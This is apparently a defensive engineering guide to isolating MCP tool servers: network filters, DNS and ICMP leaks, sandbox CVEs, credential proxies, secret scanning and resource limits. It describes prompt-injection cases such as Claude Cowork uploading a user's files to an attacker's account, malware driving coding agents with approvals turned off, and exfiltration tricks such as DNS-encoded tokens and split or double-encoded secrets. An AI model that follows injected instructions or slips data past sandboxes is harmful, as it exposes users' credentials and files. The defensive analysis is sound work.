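Docker's MCP Gateway has its own network filter, but published accounts conflict on whether it is on by default. InfoQ reported in 2025 that each tool runs with no outbound network access by default. Docker's command reference suggests otherwise, because it marks options that are on by default as "true", including `--block-secrets` and `--log-calls`, but lists no default for `--block-network`. The help text in Docker's code repository follows the same pattern.

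The filter therefore appears to be off unless the operator passes `--block-network`. *Securing MCP Servers*, also in the repository, suggests this too, because Docker writes there that it "should" list each server's permitted destinations and forbid all others. InfoQ's sentence fits Docker's proposed design better than the behaviour of a gateway started without options.

Docker's *MCP Horror Stories* (2025) includes `--block-network` in its command for a hardened gateway. This is only weak evidence that network blocking is off by default, because the command also includes `--block-secrets`, which is on by default. The article's ready-made configuration for running the gateway with GitHub's server omits `--block-network`. Anyone who copies that configuration should add the option and check from inside the tool's container that an unlisted host is unreachable.

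### What a filter can read

A firewall reads the destination address and port of each packet. It works with any protocol and needs no cooperation from the tool, so it suits a database with a fixed address. It suits web services less well because their addresses change and many sites can share one address. In a post on X about Vercel Sandbox, a cloud service that runs code in isolated environments, cramforce gives this as a reason not to filter by address. He also rejects filtering through DNS alone, since a program can skip the lookup and connect to an address written into its code.

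Other filters check the host's name. Squid reads it from the `CONNECT` request. Vercel's firewall reads it from the Server Name Indication (SNI) field in the first message of an encrypted connection. The client sends this field unencrypted so that a server hosting many sites can choose the right certificate. An SNI filter also covers encrypted database connections, and programs need no configuration to use it. Vercel offers address rules for systems that do not encrypt their traffic.

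A filter that reads the destination name from a connection's first message relies on a name the tool wrote. A hostile tool could write "api.github.com" and connect to a different address, so the filter has to look up the name itself and connect to the address it finds. Even then, on some large hosting networks, the tool can name an allowed site in the first message and a different one in the encrypted request.

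A proxy that decrypts the traffic can read the whole request. It presents itself to the tool as GitHub and to GitHub as the tool, which works only if the tool accepts the proxy's certificate. Cloudflare (2026) describes a system that creates a temporary certificate authority, an issuer of certificates, for each sandbox and sets the sandbox to trust it. Each authority has its own private key, which stays in a separate process outside the sandbox, so code in one sandbox cannot forge certificates that another would accept.

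Once the proxy can read requests, the operator can write more specific rules. Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) describes small programs that log, change or cancel each request. Vercel's *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* describes a firewall that can match the host, path, method, query and headers. Both systems can also add the credential at this point, so the tool never holds it.

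For the GitHub server, the operator could allow four kinds of request on api.github.com:

```text
GET  /repos/OWNER/REPO/issues
GET  /repos/OWNER/REPO/issues/NUMBER
GET  /repos/OWNER/REPO/issues/NUMBER/comments
POST /repos/OWNER/REPO/issues/NUMBER/comments
```

The proxy would then block requests to create a gist, read another repository or open a new issue, even if the operator had given the server a token with too many permissions.

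| The filter reads | What it misses for the GitHub server | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Address and port | Other sites and services at the same address | The operator has to update the list when GitHub's addresses change |
| Host name | Which repository a request concerns, and whether it reads or writes | The tool must support the proxy, or the firewall must read SNI |
| Decrypted request | Private text inside a comment that the rules allow | The tool must trust the proxy's certificate, and anyone who takes over the proxy can read the tokens |

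Decryption breaks programs that accept only a certificate their developers chose in advance. The proxy itself can also fail. In Anthropic's experience, gVisor, system-call filters and virtual machine software held up well, but an allowlist proxy the company wrote itself failed. Operators should prefer established proxy software where it can enforce the rule they need.

A host-name filter is enough for the issue server if its token works for only one repository. Decrypting traffic is worthwhile when the operator cannot get a token that narrow, or when the tool uses a service that handles both harmless and dangerous operations under one host name.

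### DNS

A DNS lookup can carry data out of a container even when the container cannot connect to anything. When a program looks up `something.attacker.example`, its resolver forwards the query until it reaches the server responsible for `attacker.example`. Whoever runs that server can read the `something` part of the name.

A GitHub token fits into a single DNS name, which can have up to 253 characters, with up to 63 in each label (the part between two dots). GitHub's older tokens have 40 characters and fit into one label. The issue server needs the kind that an operator can limit to one repository, which has 93 characters and fits into two. With `attacker.example` and the dots, the full name has 111 characters. Even if an encoding doubled the token to 186 characters, it would fit into three labels, and the name would have 205 characters. The attacker has the token as soon as the query arrives,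 so blocking the response would not prevent the theft.

Larger thefts are easier to notice because they take more lookups. One name has room for 233 characters of data after the 16-character domain and the dots between labels, so stealing a file of one million characters would take about 4,300 lookups. A monitor might detect that burst, but limiting the number of lookups would not stop the theft of a token that fits in one.

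OSV's *CVE-2026-12039* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, describes an allowlist in Docker Sandboxes that covered HTTP and HTTPS but not DNS. Docker's built-in DNS server forwarded any name to the host's resolver without checking the policy. VPN Central's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore sandbox bypass allows covert DNS C2 and data exfiltration* reports a similar gap in an Amazon service that runs code for agents. Researchers at the security company BeyondTrust used DNS lookups to send data out of the service's sandbox mode and to control code inside it. Amazon's documentation now states that the mode has limited external access and can resolve names, so users have to treat DNS as open.

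The remedy is a resolver that refuses names outside the allowlist. According to Vercel, its firewall applies the same list of domains to DNS as to other traffic, and its strictest mode blocks DNS completely. Stacklok says resolution in ToolHive's DNS container is "controlled" but doesn't list the names the container answers, so an operator should look up a name outside the allowlist from inside the server's container to see whether the request leaves the host.

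### UDP, ICMP and internal addresses

Web traffic has traditionally used the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), which sets up a connection before sending data. The User Datagram Protocol (UDP) sends separate packets without setting up a connection. DNS normally uses UDP, and so does HTTP/3, the newest version of the web protocol, often on port 443. A firewall rule that opens port 443 without naming a protocol can therefore let UDP traffic bypass a TCP proxy. The GitHub server's manifest specifies TCP for this reason. The problem mainly affects operators who filter an ordinary network, because UDP packets sent directly to the internet from an internal network have no route.

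The Internet Control Message Protocol (ICMP) carries diagnostic messages, such as those of the `ping` command. It has no ports, so port rules do not apply to it, and its messages can contain arbitrary data. Docker Sandboxes blocks ICMP, but OSV's *CVE-2026-12539* (2026) describes a flaw that could remove the block. The software applied the blocking rule only when it created a network. When Docker's background program restarted, it rebuilt existing networks without the rule, and a sandbox that survived the restart could send ICMP messages to any host. An operator who tested the block only at installation would not have found the flaw, so operators need to repeat the test after a restart.

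Private addresses lead to machines that are not visible from the internet, such as office databases, printers and administration pages. Many of these trust anyone on the same network. Containers can also reach the host through a gateway address that Docker provides, often 172.17.0.1. ToolHive began blocking host addresses by default in March 2026. According to the change note, reproduced in Coveralls (2026), a hostile server could otherwise attack services on the host, and users who allow general internet access do not necessarily mean to allow access to the host.

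ToolHive's `--allow-docker-gateway` option removes this protection for every port on the host, whatever ports the profile allows. A user who enables it to reach one local database therefore also exposes every other service listening on the host. According to Docker's sandbox documentation from March 2026, Docker blocks the loopback range and the main private ranges (10.0.0.0/8, 172.16.0.0/12 and 192.168.0.0/16) by default. A proxy should check for these addresses after it looks up a name, because whoever controls an allowed name can point it at a private address.

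A rule for those ranges doesn't cover 169.254.169.254, the metadata address on major cloud platforms. A virtual machine can request information about itself from this address, including temporary credentials for the cloud account, and a container on the machine may be able to do the same. If the operator runs the GitHub server in the cloud and leaves this address open, a hostile server may obtain credentials far more powerful than its own token. Palo Alto Networks lists the metadata and loopback addresses as restricted destinations and gives firewall rules that stop containers from reaching the host.

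### Blocks that fail open

A network control fails open when an error lets traffic through and fails closed when an error stops it. Anthropic's Sandbox Runtime, which restricts a program's files and network access without a container, failed open. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025) describes a bug in which the software did not properly enforce the network sandbox when a policy allowed no domains, so an empty list could leave the network open. The entry rates the severity at only 1.8 out of 10, although the bug affected programs that were meant to have no network access.

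According to Stacklok, ToolHive treats an empty list as a complete block, and its settings form warns users so that they don't choose this by accident. Harbor, a framework that runs agent tasks in containers, checks whether the host can enforce a policy. Its filter depends on a kernel feature that Docker Desktop for macOS may lack. Harbor rejects the configuration before the task starts if it detects that the feature is missing, as its *Network Policy* explains. If the kernel hides its settings, the filter fails during startup instead.

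A flaw in Vercel Sandbox could let data leave even though the firewall was working as configured. Smalley (2026), in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, reports research by the security startup AIR. A program in the sandbox could send a specially made certificate to an approved server, which would then pass the data on in a request to an attacker's server. AIR found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw, but could not rule it out.

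| Flaw | Class | Affected versions | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-12039, Docker Sandboxes | The allowlist does not cover DNS | 0.13.0 up to, but not including, 0.33.0 | 0.33.0 |
| CVE-2026-12539, Docker Sandboxes | The ICMP block disappears after a restart | 0.14.0 up to, but not including, 0.33.0 | 0.33.0 |
| CVE-2025-66479, Anthropic Sandbox Runtime | An empty allowlist leaves the network open | All before 0.0.16 | 0.0.16 |
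| Vercel Sandbox certificate flaw | An approved server contacts an outside server | Vercel runs the service, so users have no version to check | Vercel was still looking for one on October 13, 2026 |

### Data that leaves through an allowed destination

Data can leak through an approved server even when the network filter works correctly. Anthropic learned this from a report about Claude Cowork, its agent for office work, which runs code in a virtual machine. The allowlist had to include api.anthropic.com because the product cannot work without it. A malicious file in the user's folder contained hidden instructions and the attacker's access key. Claude followed the instructions and used the key to upload other files from the folder. The proxy allowed the traffic because its destination was approved, and the files arrived in the attacker's Anthropic account.

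Anthropic now treats each entry on an allowlist as a "capability grant" that permits every function the host offers. To fix the problem, it added a decrypting proxy that accepts only requests with the session token issued to the virtual machine. The proxy also blocks headers that could make Anthropic's server fetch data from elsewhere. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that models under evaluation had reached the internet through a service that their isolated environment allowed.

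The GitHub server is vulnerable to the same attack. Hostile code in the container can use an attacker's token to write to the attacker's repository through api.github.com, and a host-name filter will allow the traffic. The four request rules would block this because they specify the operator's repository. A proxy that accepts only the operator's token would also block it.

None of these rules can detect private information in a permitted comment. If an attacker's text in issue 17 persuades the agent to include part of the user's conversation in its answer, the request still has the right host, path and token. The remaining checks belong in the gateway, which can read the tool call before the server receives it.

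Docker built one such check, a short script that runs before every tool call and limits each session to one repository, a rule that Invariant Labs proposed after its GitHub attack. In the published test, the script allowed a call to a public repository and then refused a call to a private one. The article calls the rule "bulletproof", which is an overstatement because the script checks tool calls but not the connections that a hostile server makes by itself. An operator would also need a separate rule for tools that search a whole account without naming a repository. The rule adds little protection in the running example, where the token already works for only one repository.

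A narrower rule for the GitHub server would let the agent comment only on the issue that the user named. The gateway could also show the user the full text of each comment before posting it. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention as the prompts multiplied, so approval works best when the agent asks rarely. That may be the case for an agent that posts a few comments a day. If the same agent can also read the user's email through another tool, a prompt injection could get it to copy a message into a comment, which would look like an ordinary GitHub request to the network filter. In that case, the operator can remove the comment tool and let the user post the answer by hand.

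## Keep credentials out of the tool and mask those that appear

The network rules limit where the GitHub server can connect, but they don't protect its token once someone has copied it, because GitHub accepts the token from any computer. The operator therefore has to decide which programs can read the token and what GitHub lets its holder do.

A hostile program can find many credentials on an ordinary developer's machine. In August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a build tool for JavaScript projects, on npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages. Installing one ran a script named `telemetry.js`. According to Docker's *coding agent horror stories the 29 million secret problem*, the script searched for `.env` files, SSH private keys, cloud settings, npm and GitHub tokens, and cryptocurrency wallets. If the machine had an AI coding agent, the script used the agent to do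 the search, with options such as `--dangerously-skip-permissions` that turn off requests for approval. The script put what it stole in public GitHub repositories with "s1ngularity" in their names, which gave the attack its name.

GitGuardian, a company that scans code for leaked credentials, counted 2,349 distinct secrets in the stolen data. The 29 million in the title of Docker's article is not the number stolen in this attack.

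Inside the GitHub server's container, the same script would find no wallet, SSH key or cloud login, because the operator shares no host folder with the container. It would find no coding agent either. The server's own token would be the only credential the script could steal.

### Four ways to deliver a token

| Delivery | Who can read the token |
|---|---|
| Environment variable in the start command | All code in the container that runs as the server's user, anyone who can send commands to Docker on the host, and any program that can read the AI application's settings |
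| Mounted file | All code in the container that runs as the server's user, and host programs with permission to read the file |
| Value that the gateway injects when the server starts | The gateway, its secret store, and all code in the container that runs as the server's user |
| Header that a proxy outside the container adds to each request | The proxy and its secret store |

**Environment variable.** Most tool servers read their credentials from environment variables, and many installation guides have users paste the token into the AI application's settings. The settings file then stores the token in plain text, where a script like the one in the Nx attack can read it. On the host, `docker inspect` prints a container's environment variables to anyone who can run it. Inside the container, Linux lets a process read the variables of other processes that run as the same user, through the `/proc`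 system folder. Programs also tend to leak variables accidentally, for example in error reports that include the whole environment. GitHub's *Under the hood*, which describes the company's system for running agents, lists `/proc`, configuration files, SSH keys and logs among places where a manipulated agent can look for secrets.

**Mounted file.** The operator can store the token in a file on the host and mount it read-only in the container. `docker inspect` then shows only the file's path, and the token doesn't appear in a dump of the environment. Code that runs as the server's user can still open the file. A flaw that lets an attacker read any file in the container exposes the token whether it is in a mounted file or an environment variable, because `/proc` presents environment variables as files.

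A gateway can read the token from the operating system's keychain, an encrypted store for passwords, and pass it to the server when starting the container. This keeps the token out of the AI application's settings and the agent's reach. Docker recommends its own secrets management for this, so that users don't keep credentials in environment variables on the host. But the server still receives the token, as does any malicious library inside it.

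**Injection by a proxy.** The server can send its requests without a token and have a proxy outside the container add one, so malicious code in the container has no token to copy. An egress proxy that checks only host names cannot add the token, because it cannot change encrypted data. Anthropic says the operator can either use a proxy that decrypts the server's traffic or configure the server to send its requests to the proxy's own address.

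The second way is simpler for the GitHub server, provided that it lets the operator change the address of GitHub's API. Two options in the start command replace the ones for the host-name proxy:

```bash
  --network issues-internal \
  -e GITHUB_API_URL=http://issues-egress:8080 \
```

The name of the variable depends on the server. When the agent asks for issue 17, the request takes this route:

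1. The server sends `GET /repos/OWNER/REPO/issues/17` to the proxy, without a token.
2. The proxy compares the method and path with the four permitted kinds of request and refuses anything else.
3. It deletes any login header that the server sent and writes its own, which contains the token.
4. It opens an encrypted connection to api.github.com, checks GitHub's certificate and forwards the request.

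The third step also keeps hostile code from inserting an attacker's token. The first step is unencrypted, but the data crosses only the private network between the two containers. The proxy serves any client on that network, so the operator should give each tool server its own network and proxy.

Some servers refuse to start without a token. The operator can give them a meaningless placeholder, and the proxy will overwrite it.

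### Scope and lifetime

A classic GitHub personal access token with the `repo` scope can read and change every private repository that its owner can. Invariant Labs exploited this kind of broad access in its demonstration. A fine-grained token works only for the repositories and permissions that the owner selects. The GitHub server needs access to one repository and permission to read and write issues.

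Even that permission allows more than the server's two tools need, since its holder can also open, edit and close issues, and delete comments. GitHub offers no narrower permission for posting comments, so the proxy's request rules have to block the other actions.

Personal tokens can last for months. An operator can instead register a GitHub App, a program with its own identity on GitHub, which can request tokens that expire after one hour and limit each one to a single repository. Comments then appear under the app's name, so readers can tell that the user did not write them.

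A short token lifetime helps when a thief finds a token in an old log or backup. It helps much less against an automated attack such as the one on Nx, because a script can use a token seconds after stealing it. A narrow scope limits the damage in both cases, so it is the better choice if the operator has time for only one.

Injecting a one-hour token at startup works poorly because the server would hold an expired token for most of a long session. A proxy can fetch a new token without restarting the server. Docker's proxy for coding agents caches each token for 55 minutes by default, just under the one-hour lifetime.

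For the running example, the operator should therefore use a proxy that adds a one-hour token limited to issues in one repository. If the operator trusts the server's publisher, registering an app and running a proxy may be too much work. A reasonable compromise is then a fine-grained token that expires within a month, injected by a gateway at startup. Malicious code in an update could still steal this token, but could use it only on that repository's issues.

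### Placeholders in Docker Sandboxes

Docker Sandboxes uses a credential proxy for whole coding agents. Docker's *Manage credentials* explains that the user stores a key in the host's keychain and the agent sees only a placeholder, `proxy-managed`. When the agent contacts a service such as GitHub, a proxy on the host overwrites the login header with the real key, but only if the request is encrypted. On Linux machines without a keychain, the key is stored in an ordinary file that any program running as the user can read.

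Docker's documentation suggests fetching the GitHub token with `gh auth token`, which prints the token used by GitHub's command-line program. That token normally works for all the user's repositories. By default, Docker also makes stored keys available to every sandbox, unless the user ties them to one with the `--sandbox` option. The proxy keeps the agent from reading the token, but an agent that follows an injected instruction can still use it on any repository the token covers.

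For services without built-in support, the user can register a custom secret. Docker puts a random placeholder in an environment variable, and the proxy replaces it with the real value in outgoing requests. An earlier version of Docker's *Manage credentials* stated that the proxy would replace the placeholder anywhere in a request. Under that rule, an agent that wrote the placeholder into a comment could have made the proxy publish the real secret, if the secret was allowed for the service receiving the comment. Docker now replaces placeholders only in the request headers that the user chooses and leaves the body unchanged.

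A service can also send a secret back, for example in an error message that repeats the request's headers. After inserting a custom secret into a request, Docker's proxy searches the response and masks any copy of the secret before passing the response to the sandbox. It recognizes the plain value and its JSON-escaped, percent-encoded and base64 forms. If it cannot read the response's compression format, it returns an error. Docker warns that the search misses secrets split across several fields and doesn't cover WebSocket messages.

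### A key the agent can use but not read

SSH agent forwarding lets code in a sandbox log in to servers with the user's private key while the key stays on the host. To log in over SSH, a program signs a piece of data with the private key, and the server checks the signature. An SSH agent, which is unrelated to AI agents, is a small program that holds the key and produces signatures on request. Docker Sandboxes forwards the user's SSH agent into the sandbox by default, although kits (packaged configurations for AI agents) in the newest format have to request it.

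No process in the sandbox can copy the key, but Docker acknowledges that any process there can use the SSH agent to log in to servers or sign data. Malicious code could log in to any server that accepts the key and that the network policy allows. It could also push code to the user's repositories or sign a commit (a saved code change) in the user's name, and other developers would see a valid signature.

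The same applies to the GitHub server's proxy. Hostile code in the container can post as many comments as the proxy permits without learning the token. It loses access when the operator stops the container, whereas a thief with a copy of the token keeps access until the token expires or someone revokes it. This is a large improvement, but the operator still has to limit what the proxy accepts. Users who don't need SSH in a sandbox can turn off agent forwarding with the `ssh.agentForwardingEnabled` setting.

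### CVE-2026-136998

A credential proxy also has to send the key to the right place. *CVE-2026-136998*, published by the software security company Endor Labs on November 30, 2026, describes a flaw that let a malicious kit take a developer's real keys from Docker Sandboxes after a single approval. Peyton Kennedy, the researcher who found it, did not have to break out of the microVM.

A kit lists the services it uses and the domains that should receive each key. Since version 0.43.0, Docker Sandboxes has asked the developer to approve this list for kits from outside Docker. The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API* (2026) explains that the approval recorded both the service and its domains, but when the agent later sent a request, the software checked only whether the developer had ever approved the service. The proxy then sent the key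 to any domains listed in the kit's current version.

Kennedy approved a test kit that listed api.anthropic.com as its only destination, then replaced it with a version that listed a test server. No prompt appeared when Kennedy created the next sandbox, and the proxy sent a dummy Anthropic key to the test server without encryption. Deleting the sandbox did not cancel the approval. A new version of a kit could also add the attacker's server to the network allowlist without a prompt, so the allowlist did not stop the theft.

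The earlier version of Docker's credentials page said that the software would ask again when a kit requested a domain the developer had not approved. The page also said that the existence of an approval was enough to authorize using a key. The second statement matches what Kennedy found.

Kennedy tested only the Anthropic key, but 13 built-in services share the faulty code. PCQuest lists them as Anthropic, Copilot, Cursor, Devin, Droid, GitHub, Google, Groq, Mistral, Nebius, OpenAI, OpenRouter and xAI. The theft would also have been hard to notice, because the policy log recorded the connection as allowed but did not show that the proxy had added a key.

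Docker confirms in its description, reproduced in Intruder's *CVE-2026-136998* (2026), that the software recorded the approved destinations but did not enforce them. The flaw affects versions from 0.43.0 and before 0.55.0, which Docker released on November 30. According to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *请升级：Docker 沙箱曝泄密漏洞，影响 OpenAI、GitHub 等 AI 服务*, the new version enforces the approved domains separately for API keys and for OAuth, a login method that issues temporary tokens. It treats an approval that lists no domains as missing.

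Kennedy rated the flaw 8.2 out of 10 under version 3.1 of the standard severity scale and 6.9 under version 4.0. Docker rated it 5.6 under version 4.0. They disagree on whether the score should count harm to the account behind a stolen key. For a user with a GitHub token that covers all their repositories, that harm is most of the danger. Nobody has reported an attack that used the flaw, but the missing log entries make past thefts hard to rule out. Anyone who ran a third-party kit on an affected version should replace the keys the kit could use.

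The operator of the GitHub server can avoid this mistake by setting the destination in the proxy's configuration, where neither the server nor a server update can change it. If the proxy adds the token only to requests for api.github.com and logs each request, a redirected request fails and appears in the log.

### GitHub Agentic Workflows

GitHub has published a detailed design for keeping credentials away from agents in GitHub Agentic Workflows, which runs AI agents on GitHub Actions. GitHub Actions starts automated jobs when something happens in a repository, such as a new issue, and runs each job on a virtual machine. By default, all the programs in a job trust each other, and any of them can read credentials stored in environment variables and files. GitHub assumes the agent will try to read data it shouldn't, use unintended channels, and misuse the channels it has.

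The design divides the virtual machine into containers:

- The agent's container holds no credentials. It can reach the internet only through a Squid proxy with an allowlist.
- A firewall container sets up the network rules and starts the agent.
- An API proxy holds the key for the language model. The agent sends its requests to the proxy, which adds the key and forwards them.
- The MCP gateway starts each tool server in a container of its own. It alone holds the credentials for the tools, and it gives each server the ones it needs.

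The agent connects to the gateway over HTTP, and the gateway connects to GitHub's tool server over standard input and output. An agent that follows an injected instruction can therefore use the tool server to read an issue, but it cannot find the server's token by searching its own files.

GitHub had to compromise on those files because coding agents need compilers and other programs, and copying them all into a container would have lengthened setup and required opening more network destinations. *Under the hood* describes mounting the virtual machine's whole file system read-only and covering selected folders with empty ones. GitHub's *Security Architecture* instead describes a permissive mode that shares some system folders read-only, along with a writable home folder and some environment variables. Both approaches are weaker than the GitHub server's container, which starts with no host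 files. If GitHub fails to cover a folder that contains a credential, the agent can read the credential.

**Staged writes.** The agent cannot write to GitHub directly. It reads through a tool server with read-only access and submits proposed changes to a separate component, SafeOutputs, which stores them. After the agent finishes, ordinary software removes operations the workflow's author did not permit, enforces limits such as a maximum of three pull requests, and deletes secrets and unwanted links. A second AI agent then checks the changes for leaked secrets and malicious code. It has no write access and can only pass or reject them. If it passes them, a separate job with a narrow write permission publishes them.

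Staging would protect the running example well. The agent could draft an answer to issue 17, but the token that can post comments would not exist in any part of the system the agent could influence while running. The delay means an agent in a live conversation could not post an answer and then respond to the reply in the same run, so the design suits background jobs better than chat. The AI reviewer is the least certain part because it reads text that an attacker may have shaped, a weakness the fixed limits don't have.

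For public repositories, the gateway also hides content written by anyone who is not an owner, member or collaborator. This removes the easiest route for prompt injection, but it would also hide issue 17 if a stranger had opened it. A reviewer can release an issue by adding an approval label. An operator whose agent answers strangers' questions would have to approve each question or lower the threshold.

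GitHub's design assumes that an attacker may completely control an untrusted container, but it trusts the hardware, the kernel, the container software, and the firewall, API proxy and gateway containers. The gateway can use the Docker socket, so anyone who takes it over controls the virtual machine. The design does not address attacks that infer secrets from side effects such as timing. GitHub also warns that staged writes cannot correct a token issued with too many permissions.

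GitHub cautions that the API proxy does not check who is calling it, so any code in the agent's container can use the model at the owner's expense. The gateway also passes credentials to tool servers, such as the GitHub server, as environment variables, so a malicious tool server can read its own tokens even though the design protects them from the agent. An operator who does not trust the server's publisher needs a token-adding proxy in front of the server too.

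### How scanners recognize secrets

A token kept outside the container can still turn up elsewhere, since a user may paste it into an issue or a server may print it in an error message. Secret masking looks for such copies in tool calls, results and logs.

A scanner that is given a list of secrets can search for their exact values. GitHub Agentic Workflows does this before it saves a job's files. It collects the secrets that the workflow uses, finds them in text, log and configuration files, and replaces each with its first three characters and a row of asterisks. This step runs even if the job has failed. Exact matching causes few false alarms, but it cannot find a secret that is missing from the list, such as a customer's password in an issue.

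For those, scanners look for known formats. GitHub's fine-grained tokens begin with `github_pat_`, its classic ones with `ghp_`, and long-term Amazon access key IDs with `AKIA`. A random string with no fixed beginning needs a statistical test, usually of its Shannon entropy, which measures how evenly the characters are distributed:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

pᵢ is the share of the string made up of character i, and H is in bits per character. A string that repeats one character scores 0. The word "configuration" scores about 3.2, and 40 random letters and digits typically score about 4.8. A threshold of 4.5 would separate those two examples.

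Hexadecimal strings use only 16 characters, so their entropy score can never exceed 4. A 40-character hexadecimal key typically scores about 3.7, so a scanner with a threshold of 4.5 would miss it. If the operator lowers the threshold to 3.5 to catch the key, the scanner will also flag Git commit hashes, which are 40-character hexadecimal strings too. Commit hashes are public and appear often in GitHub issues, so an entropy test is a poor fit for the GitHub server. Exempting 40-character hexadecimal strings would stop the false alarms but let the key through again.

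### What happens on a match

Docker's MCP Gateway has a `--block-secrets` option that scans both the arguments an agent sends to a tool and the results the tool returns, according to Docker. If the gateway finds something that looks like a secret, it blocks the call and returns an error.

When the agent tries to post the token in issue 17, the gateway stops the call before the server receives it, so nothing reaches GitHub. By the time a secret appears in a result, though, the tool has already run. Blocking the result keeps the secret from the model, but it does not undo a comment the server has posted or recall data a hostile server has sent elsewhere. The scanner also doesn't cover the server's own connections.

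Anyone can exploit blocking by pasting a fake token into an issue, which an agent behind the gateway may then be unable to read. Redacting only the suspicious text would avoid this. The open source firewall mcpwall, listed in the Glama directory, detects secrets by format and entropy and redacts them in a server's responses. For the GitHub server, it makes sense to redact results but block outgoing comments that contain suspected secrets, since a reader can cope with a gap in an old issue, but a comment with a missing piece may mislead people.

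Even a good scanner can produce more false alarms than real finds, because few calls contain secrets. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 tool calls and 5 contain a secret. A scanner that detects 90% of secrets and raises a false alarm on 0.5% of the other calls would find 4 or 5 secrets on average and raise about 50 false alarms.

| | Calls | Blocked | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a secret | 5 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
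| Without a secret | 9,995 | about 50 | about 9,945 |
| Total | 10,000 | about 54.5 | about 9,945.5 |

About 8% of the blocked calls contain a secret. These numbers are hypothetical, but the pattern holds whenever secrets are rare. For half of the blocked calls to contain a secret, the operator would have to cut the false alarm rate to about 0.045%, an elevenfold reduction. Improving detection from 90% to 100% would hardly change the share.

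Users who see eleven mistaken blocks for every correct one are likely to turn the scanner off. An operator can avoid this by blocking only exact values and well-known formats, and logging entropy matches for later review. The log entry should contain the secret's type and location but not the secret itself.

### Encoded, split and unfamiliar secrets

Accidental leaks are easy to match because they usually contain the secret in its original form, but an attacker can change that form. In base64, a common way to write data as plain text, a message that starts with `github_pat_` starts with `Z2l0aHViX3BhdF` instead, so a scanner that searches for the original prefix misses it. A scanner can decode base64 first, but the attacker can encode the token twice, reverse it or encrypt it.

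In March 2025, attackers altered `tj-actions/changed-files`, a GitHub Actions component that more than 23,000 repositories used to list the files in a code change. The altered version read credentials from the memory of the machine running the job, encoded them in base64 twice and printed them in the job's log. GitHub masks registered secrets in these logs, but the doubly encoded text didn't match anything the masking looked for. On public repositories, anyone could read the log and decode the credentials.

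An injected instruction could also tell the agent to post the first half of a token in one comment and the second half in another. Each call passes a check that looks for the full token format, and the attacker joins the halves. Docker notes the same weakness in its response filter. A scanner could compare several calls in a session, but the attacker could then spread the token over more comments or mix it with other text.

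A scanner can miss a secret in plain text if its format is unfamiliar. An internal password such as `autumn-harbour-12` has no known prefix and consists mostly of ordinary words, so a scanner can find it only if the operator has registered it for exact matching. Very short secrets can cause false matches even when registered, because the same characters appear in ordinary text by chance. Docker requires custom secrets to have at least eight characters.

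Masking is therefore better at catching accidental leaks than deliberate theft. The agent from the earlier example that posts its configuration while asking for help would trigger the scanner, because it has no reason to hide the token. The proxy protects against hostile code by keeping the token out of the container. When a scanner finds the GitHub server's real token in a tool call or log, the operator should revoke it at once, even if the scanner blocked the call. The token should never have been there, and the scanner may have missed other copies.

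## Limit CPU, memory, processes, disk and time

A GitHub server that holds no token and can reach only api.github.com can still slow down or crash its host, because Docker doesn't limit a container's CPU time or memory by default. Docker's *Resource constraints* explains that if the host runs out of memory, the kernel kills processes to free some, and these may be unrelated to the container. Docker makes the kernel less likely to kill Docker Engine, but it doesn't protect the user's other programs this way. A bug can use up the host's memory as easily as an attacker can, for example when a server loads an issue with thousands of comments all at once.

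### How the kernel enforces each limit

On current Linux systems, which use cgroup version 2, each container's cgroup appears on the host as a folder of text files. Docker writes the operator's limits into these files, and *Control Group v2*, in the Linux kernel documentation, defines what each limit does.

The file `cpu.max` holds a quota and a period, both in microseconds. A container with the setting `100000 100000` may use 100,000 microseconds of processor time in every 100,000, which equals one CPU. Docker's `--cpus 0.5` option sets the quota to 50,000. A container that uses up its quota waits for the next period, so a calculation that needs 200 milliseconds of processor time takes about 350 milliseconds at half a CPU. The quota covers all cores together, so with a limit of one CPU, a program with four busy threads uses up its quota in 25 milliseconds and waits for the remaining 75.

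Memory has a soft limit, `memory.high`, and a hard limit, `memory.max`. Above the soft limit, the kernel slows the container's processes and tries to take memory back from them, for example by dropping cached copies of files. It never kills a process for exceeding the soft limit, and usage can rise further in extreme conditions. At the hard limit, the kernel also tries to take memory back, and if that fails, the out-of-memory (OOM) killer ends a process inside the container. A program can wait for processor time without harm, but it cannot continue without the memory it needs for its data.

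Docker's `--memory` option sets the hard limit, and Docker has no option for `memory.high`. Docker describes `--memory-reservation` as a soft limit, but under cgroup version 2 this option sets `memory.low`, which protects part of a container's memory when other programs need more and does not slow the container down.

If the host has swap, a reserved area on disk, the kernel can move some of a program's data there when memory runs short. Setting only `--memory` also allows the same amount of swap, so a container with a 256 MB limit may use 512 MB in total. Heavy swapping slows the container and can slow other programs that use the same disk. Setting `--memory-swap` to the same value as `--memory` turns swap off for the container.

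The file `pids.max` limits the number of processes. Without it, a fork bomb, a program that keeps starting copies of itself, can use up the host's process IDs before it reaches its memory limit. At the limit, the kernel blocks new processes and leaves the existing ones running. Threads count toward the limit too, so the GitHub server needs a limit above one even though it never starts another program.

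### Disk space, running time and output

Cgroups can cap how fast a container reads and writes, but not how much disk space it uses, so a slowed container can still fill a disk. Docker's `--storage-opt size` option caps the space taken by a container's own files. With the widely used overlay2 storage driver, this option works only if the host keeps Docker's data on an XFS file system with project quotas turned on.

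The GitHub server does not need the option because it can write files only to its in-memory temporary folder, whose contents count towards the memory limit. It can still fill the disk through its log, because Docker's default log driver saves everything a container writes to standard output, including every issue the server returns, and sets no maximum size. The `--log-opt max-size=10m` option limits the log's size.

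Images take up disk space before any tool runs. The 111 coding tasks in *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) needed 456 GB of images. An operator who installs many tools has to delete old images or keep Docker's data on a separate disk partition.

Running time needs its own limit because the CPU quota restricts only how fast a container uses processor time. A hung server can run for weeks. Docker's `--stop-timeout` option only sets how long Docker waits for a container to exit after asking it to stop, so the gateway or the AI application has to set a deadline for each tool call, perhaps 30 seconds for the GitHub server. The server may keep working on a request after the deadline passes, so the gateway should cancel the request and kill the container if the server does not respond.

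If the comment tool times out, GitHub may already have accepted the comment, and repeating the call would post it twice. The agent should read the issue again to check for the comment before it retries.

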